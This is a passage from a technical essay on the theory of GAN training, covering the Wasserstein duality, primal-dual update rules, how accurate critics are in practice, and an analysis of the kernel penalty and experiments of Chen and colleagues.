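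$$\sum_i a_ip_d(x_i)+\sum_j b_jp_g(x_j)+\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,(d_{ij}-a_i-b_j).$$

If any $a_i+b_j$ exceeds $d_{ij}$, increasing that $\gamma_{ij}$ lowers the Lagrangian without limit. Otherwise the minimising $\gamma$ makes the last sum zero. The dual problem therefore maximises the first two sums subject to $a_i+b_j\le d_{ij}$.

One function can replace both lists of multipliers. Define $D_i=\min_j(d_{ij}-b_j)$. This function is 1-Lipschitz, because moving from one point to another changes each term in the minimum by at most the distance between them. It also satisfies $D_i\ge a_i$, and choosing $j=i$ in the minimum shows that $-D_i\ge b_i$. Replacing $a_i$ with $D_i$ and $b_i$ with $-D_i$ thus never lowers the objective, and it respects the constraints. The result is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula:

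$$W_1(p_d,p_g)=\max_{D\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\sum_i\big(p_d(x_i)-p_g(x_i)\big)D_i .$$

In the example, scores of 2 for sevens, 1 for ones and 0 for smudges give $0.3\times2-0.3\times0=0.6$, the cost of the cheapest plan.

Arjovsky and colleagues show why the choice of distance matters with an example of two parallel lines in the plane. The data lie on one line and the generator's samples on the other, at a horizontal offset $\theta$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log2$ for every offset except zero, so its gradient there is zero and gives the generator no direction to move. $W_1$ is $|\theta|$, which falls steadily as the lines approach each other. This advantage applies to generators that move their samples, since a generator that could shift probability directly onto the data would also lower the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

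### Two meanings of "dual"

The critic solves a dual problem, but it is still the primal variable in the GAN Lagrangian. Two different pairs of problems are involved:

| Problem | Primal variables | Multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | Transport plan $\gamma$ | Critic's scores $D$ |
| GAN game | Critic's scores $D$ | Generated probabilities $p_g$ |

The constrained problem for the GAN game is to maximise $\sum_i p_d(x_i)D_i$ over 1-Lipschitz critics, subject to $D_i\le0$. The maximum is zero. With $p_g(x_i)$ as the multiplier of the $i$-th constraint, the Lagrangian is the Wasserstein GAN objective.

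The Wasserstein GAN's multipliers must sum to one after every update, whereas the original GAN's are only guaranteed to do so at the solution. Adding a constant $c$ to every score leaves the critic 1-Lipschitz and changes the Lagrangian by $c\,(1-\sum_i p_g(x_i))$. If the multipliers do not sum to one, a suitable choice of $c$ makes this term arbitrarily large. The dual function is therefore $W_1(p_d,p_g)$ on probability vectors and infinite everywhere else, so each multiplier update has to end with a projection onto the probability vectors.

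### An optimal critic

By the same argument as for the original GAN, $W_1$ is convex in $p_g$, and an optimal critic $D^*$ supplies the subgradient $-D^*$. The dual-driven update is

$$p_g\leftarrow P\big[p_g+\alpha D^*\big],$$

where $P$ is the projection onto the probability vectors. With a step size of 0.1 in the three-image example, the update adds 0.2, 0.1 and 0 to the probabilities, and the projection subtracts 0.1 from each. The generator goes from 30 to 40 percent sevens and from 30 to 20 percent smudges.

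Unlike those of the original GAN, the subgradients here are bounded. We can shift all the scores by the same constant so that their absolute values are at most half the greatest distance between two examples, and the projection cancels this shift. The standard proof then applies without any restriction on the scores, and $p_g$ converges to $p_d$ if the step sizes have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. The proof requires $W_1$ to be convex, but does not require strict concavity in the critic.

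Theorem 3 of Arjovsky and colleagues carries the same idea over to a generator network with weights $\theta$. If $D^*$ is an optimal critic for the current generator, then

$$\nabla_\theta W_1=-\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}\big[\nabla_\theta D^*(G_\theta(z))\big],$$

when both sides are well defined. As before, the resulting change in the best critic has no first-order effect, so one can hold the critic fixed and move each sample in the direction in which its score rises.

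The proviso matters in an example from *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?* (Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev, 2022), where one distribution is concentrated at 0 and the other at 1. An optimal critic can have a kink exactly at 0, so it has no gradient there. If the data are spread continuously and all the mass has to move, the gradient is unique almost everywhere and points along the line of transport.

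Arjovsky and colleagues conclude that one should train the critic to optimality, which is the dual-driven method. Improving the critic gives the generator a more reliable gradient, whereas improving the discriminator in the original GAN makes the gradient vanish. In their test on two separated Gaussians, the discriminator saturated and the critic became nearly linear. They also argue that training the critic to optimality prevents mode collapse. The best generator against a fixed critic puts all its probability on the highest-scoring examples, but a critic retrained to optimality as the generator changes soon lowers those scores.

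In their experiments, however, the critic took five steps per generator step, each on a batch of 64. They limited its slope by clipping every weight to the range from $-0.01$ to $0.01$ after each step. According to *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs* (2017), the original implementation used 100 critic steps for each of the first 25 generator steps and again after every 500 generator steps. The schedule thus lies between the two methods. Chen and colleagues classify it as primal-dual-driven.

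### Two points at distance one

The smallest example has two points at distance 1. Let $q$ be the data probability of the second point, $p$ its probability under the generator, and $u$ the critic's score for the second point minus its score for the first. The objective is $u(q-p)$, with $u$ between $-1$ and 1, and $W_1=|q-p|$.

An optimal critic sets $u=1$ when the generator produces the second point too rarely and $u=-1$ when it produces that point too often. With $q=0.5$, a start at $p=0.85$ and a step size of 0.1 for $p$, the generator moves to 0.75, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.45, then keeps alternating between 0.55 and 0.45. This happens because the distance has a kink at the solution, so the slope has the same size however close the generator is. With a constant step size, the generator gets within one step of the target and then stops getting closer, but shrinking the steps removes the oscillation.

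With one step for each player, both computed from the values at the start of the round, the updates are

$$u\leftarrow u+\alpha(q-p),\qquad p\leftarrow p+\alpha u .$$

| Round | Critic's gap $u$ | Generated probability $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 8 | −0.26 | 0.75 |
| 16 | −0.38 | 0.49 |
| 32 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 48 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| 64 | −0.05 | 0.98 |

The pair $(u,\,p-q)$ rotates about the solution, and each round multiplies its squared distance from the solution by exactly $1+\alpha^2$. One turn takes 63 rounds and increases the distance by 37 percent. In round 91 the generator stops generating the second point. The limits on $p$ then prevent the distance from growing further, and the generator swings between generating only the first point and only the second.

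Shrinking steps do not make the iterates converge. If the squared step sizes have a finite sum but the step sizes themselves have an infinite sum, the total growth is finite but the rotation never stops. With $\alpha_t=1/t$, a run that starts with an error of 0.1 and $u=0$ ends up circling the solution at a distance of 0.19. The general convergence theorem requires a strictly concave objective, and this example shows that some condition of that kind is necessary.

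Letting the critic move first stops the growth but not the rotation. Extra critic steps do not damp the rotation either, whereas extra discriminator steps gradually removed the swings in the original GAN. The critic's slope does not depend on $u$, so five steps against a fixed generator equal one step five times as large. With five critic steps of 0.1 per generator step, the run above circles once every 28 rounds, and $u$ peaks at 0.79. The critic reaches its optimum only at the Lipschitz limit, which it never hits in this run.

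### Averaging, extrapolation and optimism

The average over the run is much better than its last point. Adding up the critic's updates over $k$ rounds gives

$$\frac1k\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}(p_t-q)=\frac{u_0-u_k}{\alpha k},$$

as long as $u$ stays within its limits. In the example $u$ never exceeds 0.6 in size, so after 1,000 rounds the average generated probability is within 0.006 of the target, although the generator itself is still swinging from one extreme to the other. More generally, the inequality for averaged iterates does not need strict concavity. For the Wasserstein GAN it bounds $W_1(p_d,\bar p_g)$ directly, at a rate of $1/\sqrt k$ with a suitable step. The guarantee again applies to a mixture of all the generators visited.

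Other remedies make the last iterate converge. Extrapolation takes a trial step, computes both players' gradients at the trial point, and applies them from the original point. Optimistic steps, which Daskalakis and colleagues proposed for GANs in 2018, replace the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. Under both rules, each player responds to an estimate of the opponent's next position. In *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, Gidel, Bérard and colleagues brought averaging and extrapolation into GAN training and combined them with the Adam optimiser. They also proposed extrapolation from the past, which needs less computation because it reuses the previous gradient for the trial step.

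In the two-point game, we can calculate the effect of each rule exactly as long as the limits do not bind. The last row shows the prediction method of Yadav and colleagues, which extrapolates only the generator's move.

| Update rule | Squared factor per round | Error with $\alpha=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | $1+\alpha^2$ | Doubles in 139 rounds |
| Alternating | 1 | Circles |
| Extrapolation | $1-\alpha^2+\alpha^4$ | Halves in 139 rounds |
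| Optimistic | $\tfrac12\big(1+\sqrt{1-4\alpha^2}\big)$ | Halves in 137 rounds |
| Prediction | $1-\alpha^2$ | Halves in 138 rounds |

Extrapolation computes each player's gradient twice per round, while the optimistic rule computes it only once. None of the factors depends on how common an example is, whereas the damping of the original GAN nearly vanishes for rare examples.

For neural networks, the game is no longer linear, and the guarantees hold only near an equilibrium. In *Interaction Matters*, Liang and Stokes analyse smooth two-player games in this local setting. They find that the interaction between the players slows the convergence of simultaneous gradient steps to stable equilibria. At unstable equilibria, this interaction allows four modified methods, including optimistic steps and the prediction method, to converge exponentially.

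### The approximate Wasserstein GAN

Chen and colleagues change the objective instead of the update rule. Their "approximate WGAN" subtracts a small multiple of the squared score on real examples:

$$\min_{p_g}\max_D\;\sum_i p_d(x_i)\big(D_i-\epsilon D_i^2\big)-\sum_i p_g(x_i)D_i .$$

This makes the objective strictly concave for every example in the data, so their convergence theorem applies to the game. At the solution, $p_g=p_d$ and every score on the data is zero.

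To find the damping, let $\delta=p_g-p_d$ be the generator's error at one example, and write $p$ for $p_d(x)$. For very small steps, the score and the error obey

$$\dot D=-2\epsilon p\,D-\delta,\qquad\dot\delta=D .$$

Solutions proportional to $e^{st}$ satisfy $s^2+2\epsilon p\,s+1=0$. For $\epsilon p<1$ they oscillate and decay at rate $\epsilon p$, compared with $4p$ in the original GAN. Simultaneous steps converge only if the step size satisfies $\alpha<2\epsilon p$. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $p=0.1$, halving the error takes about 13,900 rounds at the best constant step, while the original GAN takes 34.

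A small $\epsilon$ therefore gives slow convergence. It might still seem worthwhile, since Chen and colleagues note that the training objective becomes identical to the Wasserstein GAN's as $\epsilon$ tends to zero. But they treat the limit on the critic's slope as optional, a regulariser that makes training more robust. Without it, the best score is $D_i^*=(p_d(x_i)-p_g(x_i))/(2\epsilon p_d(x_i))$, and substituting this gives the dual function

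$$g(p_g)=\frac1{4\epsilon}\sum_i\frac{(p_d(x_i)-p_g(x_i))^2}{p_d(x_i)} .$$

This is a $\chi^2$ divergence divided by $4\epsilon$, and it does not depend on the distances between examples. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, it grows to infinity instead of approaching $W_1$. If the generator produces smudges, which never occur in the data, it is infinite for any $\epsilon$, because the penalty does not apply to smudges and the critic can lower their score without limit. In the two-point game with $q=0.5$ and $p=0.85$, the dual function is 1.2 for $\epsilon=0.1$ and 12 for $\epsilon=0.01$, while $W_1$ is 0.35. Doubling the distance between the two points would double $W_1$ but leave the $\chi^2$ divergence unchanged.

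The same divergence appeared in the row that Chen and colleagues present as a new kind of GAN. The two rows describe the same game, because replacing $D$ with $2-D$ in the "other metric" turns it into the approximate Wasserstein GAN with $\epsilon=\tfrac12$.

Keeping the Lipschitz constraint gives a better approximation. In the two-point game with $q=0.5$, the dual function becomes

$$g(p)=\begin{cases}(q-p)^2/\epsilon & \text{if } |q-p|\le\epsilon/2,\\[2pt] |q-p|-\epsilon/4 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

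This is $W_1$ with its kink smoothed out. It equals 0.325 for $\epsilon=0.1$ and $p=0.85$, and it approaches $W_1$ as $\epsilon$ tends to zero.

### Smoothed transport and an inexact critic

Rounding the kink also makes the generator less sensitive to an imperfect critic. Near the solution of the exact problem, the optimal $u$ jumps between $-1$ and 1 as $p$ passes $q$, so a critic that is slightly out of date can give the generator a gradient with the wrong sign and full magnitude. Near the solution of the rounded problem, the optimal $u$ is $2(q-p)/\epsilon$, which changes gradually with $p$, and a small error in $u$ causes an equally small error in the generator's gradient.

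Sanjabi, Ba and colleagues built a training method on this principle in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Training GANs with Regularized Optimal Transport* (2018). They keep two functions, as in the dual problem with $a_i$ and $b_j$, and replace the hard constraint $a_i+b_j\le d_{ij}$ with a smooth penalty. The generator's loss is then smooth, and the inner problem only has to be solved approximately. They prove convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient of the generator's loss is zero. For a generator network, the distribution it produces at such a point need not match the data distribution.

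Lu and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same type in *Understand the dynamics of GANs via Primal-Dual Optimization*, a submission to ICLR 2019. They study objectives in which the players interact through a term linear in the discriminator, including the Wasserstein GAN's. They show that first-order training with suitable step sizes reaches a stationary point at a sublinear rate, meaning that the error falls as an inverse power of the number of rounds rather than by a fixed factor per round.

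The drawback of smoothing is that it changes the optimal critic. Korotin and colleagues measured this bias on pairs of image distributions with a known optimal critic. On their harder pair of face distributions, the gradients of a critic trained with a quadratic penalty were almost unrelated to the correct ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.11, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

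### How accurate real critics are

The slope limit is hard to enforce on an ordinary critic network. Arjovsky and colleagues did it by clipping the weights, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to enforce the limit. If the clipping range is large, the weights take a long time to reach their limits, and if it is small, the gradients can vanish in a deep network. Clipping also limits the slope to some unknown constant $K$ instead of 1, so the critic estimates $K\,W_1$ at best.

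The usual replacement is the gradient penalty, which Gulrajani and colleagues introduced in 2017. It subtracts $\lambda\,(\|\nabla D\|-1)^2$ from the critic's objective, usually with $\lambda=10$, averaged over random points on straight lines between real and generated examples. An optimal critic has slope 1 along the lines that connect each example with its partner in the optimal transport plan. That plan is unknown, so the penalty pairs examples at random.

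Korotin and colleagues tested such critics on pairs of distributions with a known optimal critic and a known $W_1$. They started from a 1-Lipschitz function, the minimum of several cones, and moved samples along lines on which its slope has magnitude 1. The function is then an optimal critic for the original and moved distributions, and the average length of the moves is $W_1$. For the image pairs, the original samples were outputs of generators trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) or CelebA (faces). Both distributions stayed fixed while the critic trained for 5,000 steps with clipping or 20,000 with the gradient penalty.

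| Image pair | True $W_1$ | Estimate with penalty | Cosine with penalty | Cosine with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 cone | 29.7 | 66.3 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, 16 cones | 18.8 | 36.2 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| CelebA, 1 cone | 58.2 | 212.1 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| CelebA, 16 cones | 29.8 | 64.4 | 0.92 | 0.48 |

The cosines compare the critic's gradients with the true ones. The gradient penalty gets the directions nearly right but overestimates the distances by a factor of two to four. Clipping gives much poorer directions, and its distance estimates are far above 100 on every pair.

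The penalty itself explains most of the overestimate. Suppose the critic has learned the exact solution multiplied by a factor $s$. Its slope is then $s$ almost everywhere, and its objective is $s\,W_1-\lambda(s-1)^2$, which is largest at

$$s=1+\frac{W_1}{2\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=10$, the predicted estimates $s\,W_1$ for the four pairs are 73.6, 36.5, 227.8 and 74.1, close to the measured values. The critic's slope exceeds the Lipschitz bound because the excess increases its main objective by more than it increases the penalty. A larger $\lambda$ would reduce the error.

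This error matters little for the generator, because multiplying every gradient by $s$ only changes the effective step size, and the RMSProp optimiser that Arjovsky and colleagues used rescales gradients by their recent size anyway. The gradient's direction matters more, and it was less accurate on harder synthetic problems. In 128 dimensions, going from 4 cones to 256 lowered the cosine from 0.92 to 0.56 for critics trained with the gradient penalty, and from 0.36 to 0.11 for critics trained with clipping. Korotin and colleagues did not train any generators against these critics. In real training the critic has only a few steps to adapt after each generator step, so its gradients may be worse.

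Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, found errors in the other direction. They trained critics with a gradient penalty for 300,000 steps on two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images each and calculated the exact distance between the sets, 41.21, by linear programming. The critics' estimates were about ten times too small. The two results are compatible because Stanczuk and colleagues divided each estimate by the critic's steepest observed slope, which produces a low estimate when a critic is steep in one spot and gentle elsewhere.

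Their test is also demanding because both sets of images come from the same dataset. If the sets were drawn at random, most of the distance between them comes from which pictures happen to be in each, and a critic would have to memorise thousands of images to detect it. However, Stanczuk and colleagues also trained a complete Wasserstein GAN on eight Gaussians in the plane, where 1,000 samples are enough for an accurate distance. At the end of training, the true distance was still 6.9 times the normalised estimate.

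### Whether a more accurate critic helps

A critic that estimates the distance between two batches more accurately can lead to worse images. Stanczuk and colleagues reproduced a method that calculates one of the two dual functions from the other by taking a minimum over the batch, as in the derivation of $D_i$ above. On CelebA, this method's estimates followed the exact batch distance very closely, while those of the gradient penalty did not. But training with this method produced blurry faces, while training with the gradient penalty produced realistic ones.

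One reason is that the distance between batches has a different minimum from the distance between full distributions. In the two-point game, suppose that 1 percent of the data are at the second point and that the critic trains to its optimum on a batch of 64 real examples. 53 percent of such batches contain no example of the second point. The generator's loss is $|\hat q-p|$, where $\hat q$ is the second point's share of the batch, and its average is smallest when $p$ is the median of $\hat q$, which is zero. The generator should therefore stop producing the second point, even though each batch is a fair sample. Bellemare and colleagues proved in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (2017) that gradients from batches can have this kind of bias at any batch size. They also warn that a critic trained to convergence would overfit the training set.

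In many dimensions, the batch distance favours average images. Two random draws from a standard Gaussian in 20 dimensions are about 6.3 apart, but each is only about 4.5 from the centre. With few samples, no example has a close partner in the other batch, so a generator that always outputs the centre can have a smaller batch distance than a perfect one. Stanczuk and colleagues observed this for Gaussians in more than 15 dimensions. On CelebA, a batch that repeats the average face had an average distance of 47.9 from batches of real faces, and a batch of cluster centres had 39.4. A batch of real faces had a larger average distance than either. Larger batches don't solve the problem, because Stanczuk and colleagues extrapolate that reducing the error to 0.1 in 20 dimensions would take more than $10^{20}$ samples.

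Stanczuk and colleagues argue that $W_1$ itself is a poor loss for images because it compares them pixel by pixel, so a photograph can be closer to an unrelated picture than to a slightly altered copy of itself. They replaced the critic with an exactly calculated, smoothed transport distance between batches, and the generated faces were still blurry. Strong smoothing means that far fewer samples are needed to estimate this distance, so they conclude that sampling error is not the only cause of the blur. But strong smoothing also changes the distance itself, so the experiment doesn't show what the exact distance between full distributions would do. The pixelwise comparison is harmless if the generator can reproduce $p_d$, because $W_1$ is zero only at $p_g=p_d$, but it matters if the generator can only approximate $p_d$.

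The loss curve is also less informative than it first seemed. Arjovsky and colleagues reported that the critic's estimate fell as image quality improved. But when Stanczuk and colleagues trained with a gradient penalty on CelebA, the loss did not fall even though the generated faces improved. In their view, this is because the loss measures how well the generator performs against its current critic rather than the distance between the generated and real data.

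These critics may be useful because their slope is limited, rather than because they are accurate. Stanczuk and colleagues trained an original GAN and a Wasserstein GAN on a low-dimensional task with discriminators that were 1-Lipschitz by construction. Both did better than they did with unconstrained discriminators, although the theory of the original GAN gives no reason for such a limit.

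## From probabilities to samples: the update a generator cannot make

The function-space guarantees assume that a generator can raise or lower $p_g(x)$ at each example separately. A real generator cannot do this, because a gradient step on its weights moves its samples only a little. To produce a kind of image it has never made before, it has to move existing samples there, through the images in between.

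A short calculation shows what the generator loses. Let $s(x)=\log(2(1-D(x)))$ be the slope of the Lagrangian in $p_g(x)$. If the generated probabilities change freely by small amounts $\Delta p(x)$, the Lagrangian changes by

$$\sum_x s(x)\,\Delta p(x).$$

If instead every sample $x$ moves by a small vector $v(x)$, the Lagrangian changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\big[\nabla s(x)\cdot v(x)\big],\qquad \nabla s(x)=-\frac{\nabla D(x)}{1-D(x)}.$$

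The sum uses the output of the discriminator $D$ at every example, including those the generator never makes, whereas the average uses only the slope of $D$ at the generator's own samples.

Suppose a real image is missing from the generator's output and the discriminator scores it at 0.99. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier update raises the image's probability from 0 to 0.39 in one round. A generator that can only move samples cannot use this score, and if $D$ is flat around its samples, they don't move.

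### Perfect discriminators

Arjovsky and Bottou argue in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that a well-trained discriminator will usually be flat there. A generator's outputs lie on a surface with at most as many dimensions as its noise vector. The MNIST generator of Chen and colleagues has 64 noise coordinates, so its outputs lie on a surface of at most 64 dimensions in the 784-dimensional image space. Real images also seem to lie near a surface of low dimension. Two such surfaces may cross, but unless they line up exactly, the crossing has probability zero under both distributions. A discriminator can then output 1 around almost every real image and 0 around almost every generated one, with zero slope at both.

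Arjovsky and Bottou also bound the generator's gradient when the discriminator is nearly perfect. If the discriminator's values and slopes are within $\epsilon$ of those of a perfect discriminator, the gradient of the original generator loss is smaller than $M\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$, where $M$ is a bound on how strongly the generator's outputs respond to its weights.

They trained a convolutional GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy reached 100 percent, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations. After 4,000 iterations, the gradient of the original generator loss had fallen by five orders of magnitude in the best case. With the alternative loss $-\log D$, the gradient grew and became noisier, and updating the generator with it made the images worse.

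Their theorems show that a flat perfect discriminator exists, but not that training will find it. But for the original loss, every differentiable perfect discriminator has zero slope at the generated samples, because its output there is 0, the lowest possible value. A network's output is never exactly 0, so it only approaches this limit. The alternative loss still updates the generator near the limit, but whether the update moves the samples towards the data depends on $\nabla a$, the slope of the raw score at those samples.

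### What the loss leaves undetermined

The discriminator's loss does little to determine that direction. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) traces vanishing gradients more directly to training on finite samples. In *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs*, Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues (2021) show that on a finite training set, the loss depends only on the discriminator's values at the training points. The discriminator's optimization problem therefore has either no optimal solution or infinitely many, and the slope of an optimal discriminator at a sample is undefined.

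The original GAN has no optimum in terms of raw scores when the real and generated samples don't overlap, because raising the real scores and lowering the generated ones always improves the objective. The least-squares GAN, which trains the scores towards fixed targets, has infinitely many optima.

Franceschi and colleagues also argue that the generator's gradient can be nonzero even when the divergence is constant. When a few samples move slightly, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two finite sets stays at $\log 2$, so its derivative is zero. But the generator follows a different gradient, computed with the discriminator held fixed.

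This objection has a limit, because the generator gets no useful gradient when both players use the same loss and the discriminator is exactly optimal. With the discriminator held fixed, moving the samples cannot raise the objective above its maximum over all discriminators. That maximum is constant and equals the current value, so the objective is at a peak and its slope, if it exists, is zero. In practice, the two losses often differ, and the discriminator often has not reached its optimum.

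The network's architecture then determines what the loss does not. Franceschi and colleagues model the discriminator as an infinitely wide network, whose training depends on a fixed function $k(x,y)$, the neural tangent kernel. This kernel measures how much a weight change that raises the output at $y$ also raises the output at $x$, so training on a finite set of points determines the output everywhere. With smooth activation functions, the trained discriminator has a gradient at every point. With bias terms and the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, it has a gradient almost everywhere.

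For a critic that starts at zero, trains for time $t$ on the Wasserstein GAN's objective and has no slope limit, the score is

$$D_t(x)=t\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_d}[k(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_g}[k(x,y)]\Big).$$

If the critic restarts from zero before each generator step, the generator descends the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the difference between two distributions using the kernel $k$. Franceschi and colleagues conclude that a GAN doesn't need a Lipschitz constraint to have useful gradients. They tested this on eight Gaussians, moving the samples directly instead of training a generator network. With the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network, the samples matched the target perfectly under this objective, while a standard Gaussian kernel did worse.

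### A generator stuck at zero

Chen and colleagues use a flat discriminator to explain mode collapse. In their Claim 1, all the data are at $x=1$ and all the generated samples are at $x=0$. The discriminator outputs 0 when $x$ is within $\delta$ of 0, and 1 when $x$ is within $\delta$ of 1, with $\delta<\tfrac12$. They claim that neither a standard GAN nor a Wasserstein GAN can leave this state.

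This is correct for the original GAN. The objective is $\log D(1)+\log(1-D(0))=0$, its highest possible value, so the discriminator cannot improve. The discriminator's slope at 0 is also zero, so the generator does not move.

The convergence theorem of Chen and colleagues requires discriminator outputs between $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$. These outputs fall outside that range, but enforcing it would not help, because a discriminator that outputs $\epsilon$ around 0 and $1-\epsilon$ around 1 is optimal within the range and just as flat. The generator in the theorem avoids the stall only because it can raise $p_g(1)$ directly.

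For the Wasserstein GAN, the claim is false. The critic would have to rise from 0 at $x=\delta$ to 1 at $x=1-\delta$, so its slope would be at least $1/(1-2\delta)$ somewhere. For $\delta=0.1$, that is 1.25, but a 1-Lipschitz function cannot be steeper than 1. The optimal critic must rise by exactly 1 between $x=0$ and $x=1$, so it is a straight line with slope 1 there. It has no flat part in that interval, so a sample anywhere between 0 and 1 moves towards the data.

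The proof by Chen and colleagues checks the Lipschitz condition only for the pair 0 and 1. *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2019) studies this weaker condition, which limits differences in the critic's values only between real and generated points. This condition gives the same Wasserstein distance, but a critic that equals 1 on the data and 0 on the samples can be optimal without having a useful slope. The slope of 1 along the lines of transport depends on the full Lipschitz condition.

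### A kernel estimate of the missing probabilities

To make the generator follow the multiplier update, Chen and colleagues add a penalty to its loss. They first estimate the generated probability at each real example $x_i$ in the batch from $m$ generated samples:

$$\hat p_g(x_i)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m e^{-\|G(z_j)-x_i\|^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Each term is close to 1 for a sample that nearly coincides with $x_i$ and close to 0 for a distant one. The width $\sigma$ determines what counts as distant. The multiplier rule then gives a target value,

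$$\tilde p_g(x_i)=\hat p_g(x_i)-\alpha\log\big(2(1-D(x_i))\big),$$

and the penalty is the squared difference between the target and the estimate, averaged over the real examples. During the generator's step, the target stays fixed. The gradient of the penalty for one real example is therefore

$$2\alpha\,\log\big(2(1-D(x_i))\big)\;\nabla_\theta\,\hat p_g(x_i).$$

The penalty gives the generator the discriminator's output at real examples, which the standard generator loss does not use. The step moves samples closer to $x_i$ when $D(x_i)$ is above one half and away from $x_i$ when it is below. At the ideal solution every output is one half, so the gradient of the penalty is zero.

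A sample at distance $r$ from a real example changes the estimate at the rate $\frac{2r}{\sigma^2}e^{-r^2/\sigma^2}$. In Claim 1 the distance is 1, and with $\sigma=0.5$ this rate is 0.15, which is enough to move the sample. In the corresponding experiment, however, the data are at 1 and the samples start around $-3$. At a distance of 4, the kernel weight is

$$e^{-16/0.25}=e^{-64}\approx1.6\times10^{-28},$$

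and the rate is about $5\times10^{-27}$. Adam, the optimiser in this run, enlarges small gradients, but a constant in its denominator, usually $10^{-8}$, prevents it from doing so here. After 2,000 iterations Chen and colleagues reduced $\sigma$ to 0.1. The weight at a distance of 4 is then $e^{-1600}$, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero.

The samples reached the data in the reported run, but the kernel cannot have moved them across the initial gap. A few samples may have started much closer to the data and moved the others through the shared weights, or the discriminator may not have been completely flat.

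A larger $\sigma$ gives more weight to distant samples but blurs the estimate. With $\sigma=4$, the weight at a distance of 4 is 0.37, but a sample one unit from a real example gets 94 percent of the weight of an exact match. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a wide kernel and narrowing it during training.

In high dimensions, no kernel width $\sigma$ works well. For two independent draws from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the squared distance is about 6,144 and typically varies by only 2.6 percent. If $\sigma$ is much smaller than the typical distance, every weight is practically zero. If $\sigma$ is about equal to that distance, nearly all weights lie between 0.35 and 0.39, so the estimate hardly distinguishes between images. Real photographs vary less freely than Gaussian noise, which weakens the effect. Chen and colleagues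 propose computing the kernel on low-dimensional features from another network, and leave high-resolution images to future work.

Adding noise to both real and generated samples, as Arjovsky and Bottou recommend, can work over longer distances. Suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 blurs the two points at $-3$ and 1. The optimal discriminator's score is the log ratio of the two densities, $a(x)=16x+16$, whose slope is 16 everywhere. At $x=-3$ the output $D$ is about $10^{-14}$, so the original loss still gives almost no gradient, but the alternative loss gives the full slope of 16. This assumes that the discriminator has learned the exact ratio, but when the distributions overlap so little, training on a finite batch does little to push it toward that ratio.

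*Gradient Flow Drifting* (2026) also uses kernel estimates, moving samples to reduce divergences between kernel-smoothed distributions. On two-dimensional test data, a mixture of the reverse Kullback–Leibler and $\chi^2$ divergences produced mostly precise samples and quickly found all the modes. The choice of kernel mattered there too, since samples jittered near the data with a Laplace kernel, which has a sharp peak, but not with a Gaussian kernel.

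### The experiments of Chen and colleagues

In the toy run, the samples of the standard GAN and the Wasserstein GAN were still around $-3$ after 8,000 iterations, and their discriminators had hardly changed. The Wasserstein result does not support Claim 1, because the critic differed from the one in the theory. Chen and colleagues clipped its weights between $-1$ and 1, which for a hidden layer of 64 units permits slopes far above 1. They also applied a ReLU to its output, which the usual Wasserstein critic does not have. Once the critic's raw score for the generated samples is negative, the output is zero around them and the generator receives no gradient. If the raw scores for the real examples are negative too, the critic also stops learning.

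With the penalty, a GAN covered all eight modes of a mixture of Gaussians on a circle of radius 2. Neighbouring modes are 1.53 apart, and the initial kernel, with $\sigma^2=0.1$, has a weight of about $7\times10^{-11}$ at that distance. A mode therefore exerts almost no pull on samples in the next one. But the generated samples were widely dispersed at the start, so the penalty mainly had to attract nearby samples to each mode and keep them there.

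For images, Chen and colleagues used the Inception score, which rises when a classifier clearly assigns each image to one class and the classes appear equally often. On MNIST, the penalty raised the score from 8.8 to 9.8. The maximum for ten classes is 10, which a generator could reach by producing only one perfect image of each digit, so the score does not measure variety within a class.

A harder test stacks three random MNIST digits as the colour channels of one image, which gives 1,000 possible combinations.

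| Method | Combinations generated |
|---|---|
| Baseline without the penalty | 526 |
| With the penalty | 827 |
| Unrolled GAN, 5 steps (Metz and colleagues) | 732 |
| Unrolled GAN, 10 steps (Metz and colleagues) | 817 |
| Mode-regularised GAN (Che and colleagues) | 969 |

The increase from 526 to 827 is the best evidence for the penalty, because only the generator's loss differs. But the baseline, as the algorithm defines it, uses the original generator loss, whose gradient vanishes when the discriminator is confident, so switching to $-\log D$ might also have produced part of the gain. The lead of ten combinations over ten-step unrolling is too small to mean much without repeated runs, though the penalty needs less computation. Che and colleagues used a more complex network, which by itself helps on this test.

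On CIFAR-10, training with the penalty gave an Inception score of 4.53. A Wasserstein GAN with a similar network scored 3.82, and DCGAN, a convolutional GAN with a more complex network, scored 6.40. Real images score 11.24. Differences in architecture may thus affect the score more than the penalty does, and Chen and colleagues say they did not aim to outperform other GANs.

None of these experiments tests whether the target from the multiplier rule causes the improvement. A kernel penalty that pulled samples towards real examples regardless of the discriminator's output would be a natural control, but the paper does not include one.

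### Bad basins in the positions of samples

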